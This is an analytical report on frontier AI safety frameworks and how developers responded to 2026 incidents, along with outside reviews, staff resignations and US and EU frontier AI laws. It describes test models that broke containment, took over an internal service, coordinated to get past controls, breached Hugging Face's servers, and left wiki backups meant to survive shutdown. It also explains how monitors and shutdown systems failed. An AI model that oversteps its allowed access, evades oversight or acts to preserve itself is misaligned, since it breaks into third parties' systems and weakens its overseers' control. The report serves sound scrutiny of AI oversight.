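The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit are a fairer test than most promises because they set a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, and called for something outsiders could see.

Several companies met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so they had little to do to keep the promise, but Meta published its first one about a week before the summit. Some of the companies that published their first frameworks in 2025 probably did so because they had promised to. That makes the promise one of the better examples of a voluntary commitment changing what companies do, although the change in this case was publishing a document. *Second key update* (2025), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources of an update to the International AI Safety Report, warns that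 companies' implementation of the frameworks can be mixed.

Stelling and colleagues name six other signatories that had published no framework by the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two of these, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed after the summit. Two more of the original sixteen signatories are missing from METR's list, so as many as eight companies may have broken the promise.

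In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Its reviewers objected that Z.ai leaves the management of existential risk to government guidance. Companies that follow the European code of practice must give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so some may have unpublished ones. Submitting a framework privately could satisfy the regulator, but it wouldn't fulfil a promise to publish.

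xAI met the deadline only with a draft. In February 2025 it said that it planned to release an updated version within three months, but it did not publish one until August. In the meantime, in July, it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Stelling and colleagues count this as a failure to follow through, because xAI had committed to share its test results. The card appeared in August.

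Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded thresholds in xAI's February draft, and the final August version no longer contained those thresholds. xAI may have had technical reasons for removing them, but it did so after releasing a model that exceeded them.

Two better-resourced companies also released models in 2025 without a safety report:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** Google released it in March and published a model card about three weeks later. The company explained that the first release was experimental.
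- **GPT-4.1:** OpenAI released it in April without a safety report. The company replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and therefore did not need a separate one.

Both replies depend on definitions. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, so OpenAI's promise arguably covered it. But by 2025 "frontier" had come to mean something much more advanced, and nobody had the authority to decide which meaning applied. Google's explanation is weaker because people could already use the model, and calling a release experimental does not make it less risky.

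These lapses did not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely. A company can test a model thoroughly but publish the results late, or test it poorly and still publish a long report on time. A missing report mainly prevents outsiders from finding out how well the model was tested. It also suggests that the company put releasing the model ahead of publishing the report, since it could have delayed the release until the report was ready.

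The record for 2026 is also mixed. Critics dispute whether OpenAI applied the safeguards it had promised when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. But Anthropic published its promised risk reports in February and August. These reports cover misalignment, so they gave outsiders something more useful to examine than a new framework would have.

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment and Google DeepMind withdrew its promise of a hold, so neither will appear on any list of missed deadlines. Studies that compare companies' conduct with their current promises can't detect these withdrawals, which affect the promises that would have been hardest for the companies to keep.

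## How developers responded to the safety failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had also entered real systems during tests. All four companies had frontier safety frameworks by then, and some of their responses took up time and computing power.

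### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and switched off some of the safeguards its released models have, to see the models' full abilities. The breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and, more importantly, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which was misalignment on a small scale. OpenAI explained in a technical report in August that the models were trying to solve the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold relevant material, including solutions. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

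OpenAI was not monitoring the research model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But staff had already seen several warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What OpenAI did |
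|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages on an internal service and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not grasp the significance in early July |
| 26 June | Took control of the internal service | Staff investigated an alert the next day and let the test continue |
| 4 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
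| 8–13 July | Reached the internet through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it on 20 July |

The decision of 27 June is the most troubling part of this history. An alert flagged the activity, and responders correctly traced it to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later, OpenAI fixed specific flaws but didn't recognise that the models were working together to get around its controls. The next escape began one day after testing resumed. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

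OpenAI was also slow to explain the incident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the models were its own (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short one. When other AI executives demanded more information, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI gave a fuller account at a security conference in August and published its technical report on 26 August.

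### Other incidents

In June, OpenAI's agents had also left messages on a German wiki, some meant to preserve information in case individual agents were shut down. When the administrator began deleting the pages, one agent made a backup page designed to survive longer. OpenAI acknowledged the incident and called it misalignment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

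The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet during one of its tests. As OpenAI acknowledged, the institute thought this may have happened because nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could use the internet for.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

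The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta had made a similar disclosure. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

In the cases OpenAI and Anthropic have described, the models mostly went too far in pursuing a task, and there is little sign that escaping human control was itself a goal, so the incidents are less alarming than the word "escape" suggests. But loss of control requires a model to have the ability, opportunity and inclination to undermine oversight. The OpenAI models had some ability and opportunity, and their strong drive to finish a task gave them a limited form of the inclination.

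### The August pause and the new monitoring

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced broader measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards worked. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure.

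OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. From August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as Sol.

In OpenAI's new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the alert concerns a critical security boundary and they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false.

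That last rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June by requiring staff to have a reason for letting a test continue. At the time, they could let one continue because they saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. This is much less than a fifth of the company's total computing power, but it is a continuing expense that a company in close competition could be tempted to cut. An hour from detection to pause is also a long time for agents that can take thousands of actions, so the system depends on containment holding until the pause.

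### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, while dealing with the breach, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

As its framework required, OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold.

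OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026) and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026). It had already been strengthening the safeguards for almost a month, so the release was less hasty than the two-day gap suggests. OpenAI also limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate defensive work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

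This is one of the clearest cases of a capability threshold changing a developer's conduct before the model had caused known harm. However, OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it continued the Astra work that met its new requirements. It kept that promise only if those requirements were adequate, which OpenAI decided for itself. The Hugging Face breach had also happened only weeks earlier, so it is impossible to know how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the framework alone.

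The threshold also did nothing about the model that caused the breach. The framework measured how well a model could hack but set no limit on its inclination to get around OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to comply with the law, applied to internal use in only some cases.

OpenAI said its later tests showed that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the breach. If so, its customers were better protected than the breach suggests, but OpenAI had left its most capable research model without effective safeguards that it already had. It had a good reason to switch them off for a test of hacking ability, but the test environment then needed to be much better isolated.

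### The September escape

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new measures, another research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed (Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). The model ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

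OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second pause in about two months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also links this pause to the September escape.

The repairs went further this time. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training environments without a live internet connection. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack these environments, and they found new ways out of the isolation, which the company could then close. Finding such flaws in a deliberate exercise is far better than learning about them from a victim, but it also suggests that more remain, because each new generation of models may find some that the last one missed.

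OpenAI also built a central system to replace the kind of shutdown that had failed. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds. The design also stops the models if the control system fails. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, so a fast way to halt models would have helped in September, when the shutdown failed, but not in June, when staff saw the alert and decided to continue.

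OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of these controls, adds a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review matters more for misalignment.

### The unfinished framework and the call for shared limits

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It said the change was part of a general tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. By early December it had apparently not published the new version.

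In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

This would move the main decision from release to training, where the 2026 failures happened. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't yet require OpenAI to stop a training run if the argument for safety is weak. Until the new framework appears, the company's strictest controls will exist mainly in blog posts, and outsiders will find it hard to tell if it relaxes them.

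OpenAI has also asked for rules that would bind its rivals. In September, it promised to work for international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. In November, Pachocki called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

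OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to tell when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower numbers are better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to distort by accident, but comparisons are fair only if every company uses the same text and counts it in the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity alone could miss the kind of progress that led to the 2026 incidents. It also doesn't measure whether a model is inclined to respect limits.

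The larger gap is that OpenAI has not set the first limit. It wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not said what would count as passing. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the proposal leads to an agreement with numerical limits, but it fairly describes the text so far.

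OpenAI argues that its pause hurt its competitive position and that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors. Anthropic used a similar argument to justify dropping its pause commitment. OpenAI's argument is more credible because OpenAI had actually paused before making it.

### What Anthropic and Google changed

Much less appears to be public about how Anthropic and Google changed their testing. Anthropic later delayed releases and training, and Google later limited access to Gemini 4 Argon. These were their most visible steps, but they served other purposes. Anthropic's delays give it more time for safety work, but slower development does not by itself make a configuration error less likely to connect a model to the internet.

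After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic looked for incidents of its own and then published an unflattering judgment of its models. That response was useful even without a new rule. It suggests that one company's failure can lead others to learn more about their own systems, which is one way an industry can learn faster than any single company.

### How much OpenAI learned

There is evidence that OpenAI learned from its failures, most of it from after August. In July, its models had been reaching the internet for eleven days before staff noticed the activity that led them to the breach. In September, monitoring caught a similar problem in 15 minutes. The two cases differ in scale and setting, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. After the second failure, OpenAI also redesigned its training environments, whereas in early July it had fixed particular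 flaws and resumed work within two days.

The pauses are weaker evidence. Both were short, one about two weeks and the other eleven days, and they came when lawmakers from both parties and state law enforcement officials were calling for more scrutiny. A company that had learned little might well have paused too. The models had also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the company had a selfish reason to contain them. That makes the pauses less of a sacrifice, but the better containment is more likely to last because the company benefits from it directly.

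The monitoring requirement is more informative than either pause because it places a continuing burden on OpenAI, but it had been in place for less than four months by early December. The test will be whether OpenAI keeps to it when doing so delays an important model and no recent scandal makes the delay easy to justify.

Apart from the rule that slowed Astra, most of the new controls followed a failure they might have prevented. OpenAI required monitoring after an unmonitored model broke into another company, and built a reliable way to stop its models after the old one failed. Learning from accidents is normal and works well when accidents are small, but it offers much less protection when the first failure may be the catastrophe itself. The attacks OpenAI now stages on its own training environments are more encouraging than these repairs because they are meant to find failures before they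 happen.

However, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the report is right, then in the same month as the breach, OpenAI disbanded the group best placed to apply its lessons. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors may eventually help settle such disputes.

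### Why incident counts are hard to read

Companies disclosed far more incidents of this kind in the summer of 2026 than before. The number of known incidents depends on how many happen, what share of them companies detect, and what share of those they disclose, so the increase alone does not show that the hazard rose sharply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 incidents happen in one year. Companies detect 25% of them and disclose 40% of those, so the public hears of two. The next year only 10 incidents happen, but companies detect 80% and disclose 75% of those, so the public hears of six. Reported incidents have tripled even though actual incidents have halved. The public would also hear of six if the detection and disclosure rates had stayed the same and actual incidents had tripled to 60.

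All three factors probably changed in 2026. Anthropic found its incidents after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look, so part of the summer's increase came from searching. OpenAI became more candid, but partly under pressure, and the Hugging Face breach would have become known anyway because the victim announced it first. OpenAI detected the September escape quickly because its monitoring had improved, but better detection can't explain the escape itself, which was new and happened after the company had strengthened its defences.

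The incidents also involved abilities that earlier models mostly lacked. A model that can't find unknown security flaws will stay in a badly isolated environment, and its developer may mistake the model's weakness for good containment. Some of these environments had probably been inadequate for a long time, but the danger became visible only when models could exploit them. If so, exposure rose faster than safeguards improved, at least until the autumn.

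Better data would distinguish between these explanations. Companies could report when each incident happened, when it was found and by whom, and how many hours of testing they had run, so that outsiders could calculate a rate. They could also repeat the same scenario with the same safeguards for each new model and publish how often the model oversteps its limits. A falling rate would be good evidence of progress, unless the models had simply become better at recognising the tests.

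## Findings of outside reviewers and testimony of departing staff

Because developers hold most of the data on how their models behave, outsiders can usually check a company's account of its own risk only if the company gives them access or an insider speaks publicly. Both happened in 2026. The nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was still low, but mainly for a reason that will weaken as models improve.

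### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

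Anthropic makes an argument with several layers:

- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
- The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic has missed.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment. If a model did have the general, hidden kind, Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely".

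The METR researchers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

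Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods could miss an increase, a series of "low" ratings wouldn't show that the risk was staying low.

The researchers judged only what Anthropic had written, so the company may have had better evidence that it left out. But it had a strong incentive to include its best arguments.

### Why safety from limited capability fades

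A model can be safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because safeguards would stop it, or because its training left it with no inclination to try. Only the first kind of safety disappears as models become more capable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being seriously misaligned. If it is, it has a 2% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and if it is capable enough, a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.01%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, while the safeguards and the chance of misalignment stay the same, the probability rises 25-fold to 0.25%. To bring it back to 0.01%, the developer would need safeguards that fail 2% of the time instead of 50%.

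The real change could be worse than this, because a more capable model may also be better at evading safeguards, or milder, if alignment training improves. Either way, a developer whose models are safe mainly because they are weak needs another way to keep them safe before they become capable enough to be dangerous.

Anthropic's own ratings have moved as this reasoning predicts. The company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept revising its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same months, so its framework was developing while its estimate of the danger rose. Neither rating is numerical, though, and part of the increase may reflect a more careful assessment.

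METR's reviews of a related danger, automated AI research, show a similar change. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about the use of its model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the work.

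By November METR was less reassuring. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different models and somewhat different questions, so they don't measure a rate of change. They do suggest that, within months, the argument that models weren't capable enough to pose this risk was becoming weaker.

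### From testing finished models to working inside companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues that such testing couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testers who see only a finished model also learn little about how the company monitors its own use of AI.

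Some earlier reviews went further. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, answered written questions and allowed interviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the danger that such agents might start running without the company's permission.

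Anthropic then gave METR what it calls employee-like access, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

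A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI agents behave, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. OpenAI agrees on a separate scope with each group.

| Arrangement | What the reviewers examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | The company's risks, using its internal tools | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
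| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, during training, testing and internal use | Apollo publishes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | The same terms as for Apollo |

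OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he argues that the pilots don't meet OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access.

By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had limited access during an AI safety pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

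Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. That right matters a lot because, without it, readers might take an inconclusive report as a reassuring one.

### What deeper access has produced

Outside review has already helped Anthropic find a security incident it had missed. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set the search had missed. These included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing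 else as serious.

This is good evidence that the prospect of outside scrutiny can change what a company does. It also supports METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods, because the company didn't know about the January incident when it rated misalignment risk "very low" in February.

However, developers can give reviewers access to evidence without letting them publish it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

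Anthropic's reason is fair, since spreading methods for faster AI research could increase the hazard elsewhere. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Anthropic removed nothing from the lightweight October review, but METR had seen much less evidence when writing it. When METR has deeper access, readers have to rely more on its judgment, so its independence matters more.

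### How independent the reviewers are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers valuable enough to compromise METR's independence. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through intermediaries, to investors in Anthropic.

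The last objection is that METR has access only because Anthropic invited it, and could lose that access if the company changed its mind. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners have the authority of the state.

METR has called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate and suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold, which a reviewer that simply protected Anthropic would be unlikely to do. However, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in both reviews of the August report and in the May review. It may well have been right each time, but it has yet to show that it would reject a conclusion when doing so could delay an important model.

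The objections about size and power are stronger because they hold even if everyone at METR is impartial. Six people can't follow everything that happens in a company with thousands of employees, and they can report a danger but can't stop a training run.

METR refuses cash from OpenAI too, but an assessor that depended on OpenAI's fees would have a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Anthropic argues that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. Public money would remove one source of dependence, but the company would still control access unless a law guaranteed it.

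### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he said many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also thought preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

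In a public reply, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that people at the company believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hopkins (2026) reports in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also supported Coxon.

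By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

In his reply, Hubinger agreed only partly with the man who had quit over safety, though Hopkins treats the reply as a safety chief's agreement. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic fear extinction and that the company lacks a plan, but he did not agree that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.

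### Hubinger's two estimates

Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low. He was worried instead about superintelligence that might emerge when AI systems improve themselves. A year earlier, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had similarly called most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones.

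Taken together, Hubinger's estimates imply that the hazard will rise. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1% a year. If the first two years carried a risk of 0.1% each, the other eight would have to average about 1.3% a year to reach the same total. The implication holds unless by "low" he meant a risk of around 1% a year.

This is one person's judgment, and he gave no calculation for it. But he helps lead Anthropic's safety research and expects the danger to grow despite the company's framework, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the framework shows that hazard is falling.

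### How much the testimony is worth

Employees see things that outsiders don't, such as which warnings managers ignore and which tests staff rush. Robinson's job was especially relevant because he saw how OpenAI turned its internal evidence into public safety reports. Coxon's experience is less directly relevant. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only in July 2026, so he knew OpenAI far better than Anthropic, the company he was leaving.

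People who resign in protest are also a self-selected group. In companies with thousands of employees, a few would probably leave with serious objections even if the companies were handling the risk well, and satisfied employees rarely say so publicly. Two resignations are therefore weak evidence about what most staff think. Those who stay have reasons to keep quiet, including their pay and company shares, so their silence doesn't show that they are content.

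Hubinger's statement is more credible in one respect, because it could damage the company he still works for. He had an obvious reason to reassure the public, but he admitted that Anthropic has no adequate plan.

Departing employees' most widely reported statements are too general to check. An outsider can't test a claim that a company's culture is broken or that it is gambling with people's lives. If a former employee named a test that managers had skipped or a warning they had overruled, embedded reviewers and regulators would have something to investigate. Legal protection for whistleblowers could make such disclosures less risky.

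## What the frontier AI laws and the European code of practice require

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all given frontier safety frameworks a place in law. California already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York will do so from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. None of the three state laws limits how much risk a developer may take. The EU requires developers to reduce serious risks, but under its code of practice each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable.

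### The rules compared

The three state laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard because developers operate the same models nationwide.

The table compares the laws using the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in the online archive AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois deadlines and fines come from the engrossed bill, which predates the version the governor signed. The EU fine is the maximum under Article 101 of the AI Act.

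| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Computing power used in training | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Revenue at which the heaviest duties apply | No minimum | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| What developers publish | Summaries of framework and model reports, as necessary | Framework, and a report with each new model | As in California, but with a detailed framework | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
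| What the government receives | Full framework and model reports | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required level of safety | Risk the developer judges acceptable | None | None | None |
| Who checks | EU AI Office | Attorney General | Financial regulator and Attorney General | Yearly auditor, emergency agency and Attorney General |
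| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's maximum fines are much larger than California's. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, or 3% of its turnover. California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law classes as large.

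### What the states require of developers

All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The last two cases include misalignment, so in this respect the laws cover more than most company frameworks did in 2025.

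SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each subject. It could comply while accepting a high risk of catastrophe, as long as it followed the approach it described and didn't mislead anyone about the danger. California's legislators wrote in the law's statement of purpose that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, but they did not make due care a duty.

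Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a basic report with each model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. A careless company with a powerful model and little revenue would therefore face less risk of penalties under these laws than its larger rivals. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

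California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and require large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, might have qualified, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have. These protections cover disclosures to officials and to certain people inside the company, not public statements like Coxon's. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees in other roles who report violations of SB 53.

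New York differs from California mainly in how much power it gives its regulator. Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Later amendments created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and demand further disclosures. Large developers must pay for the office and register with it before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Registration resembles a licence but requires only the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts.

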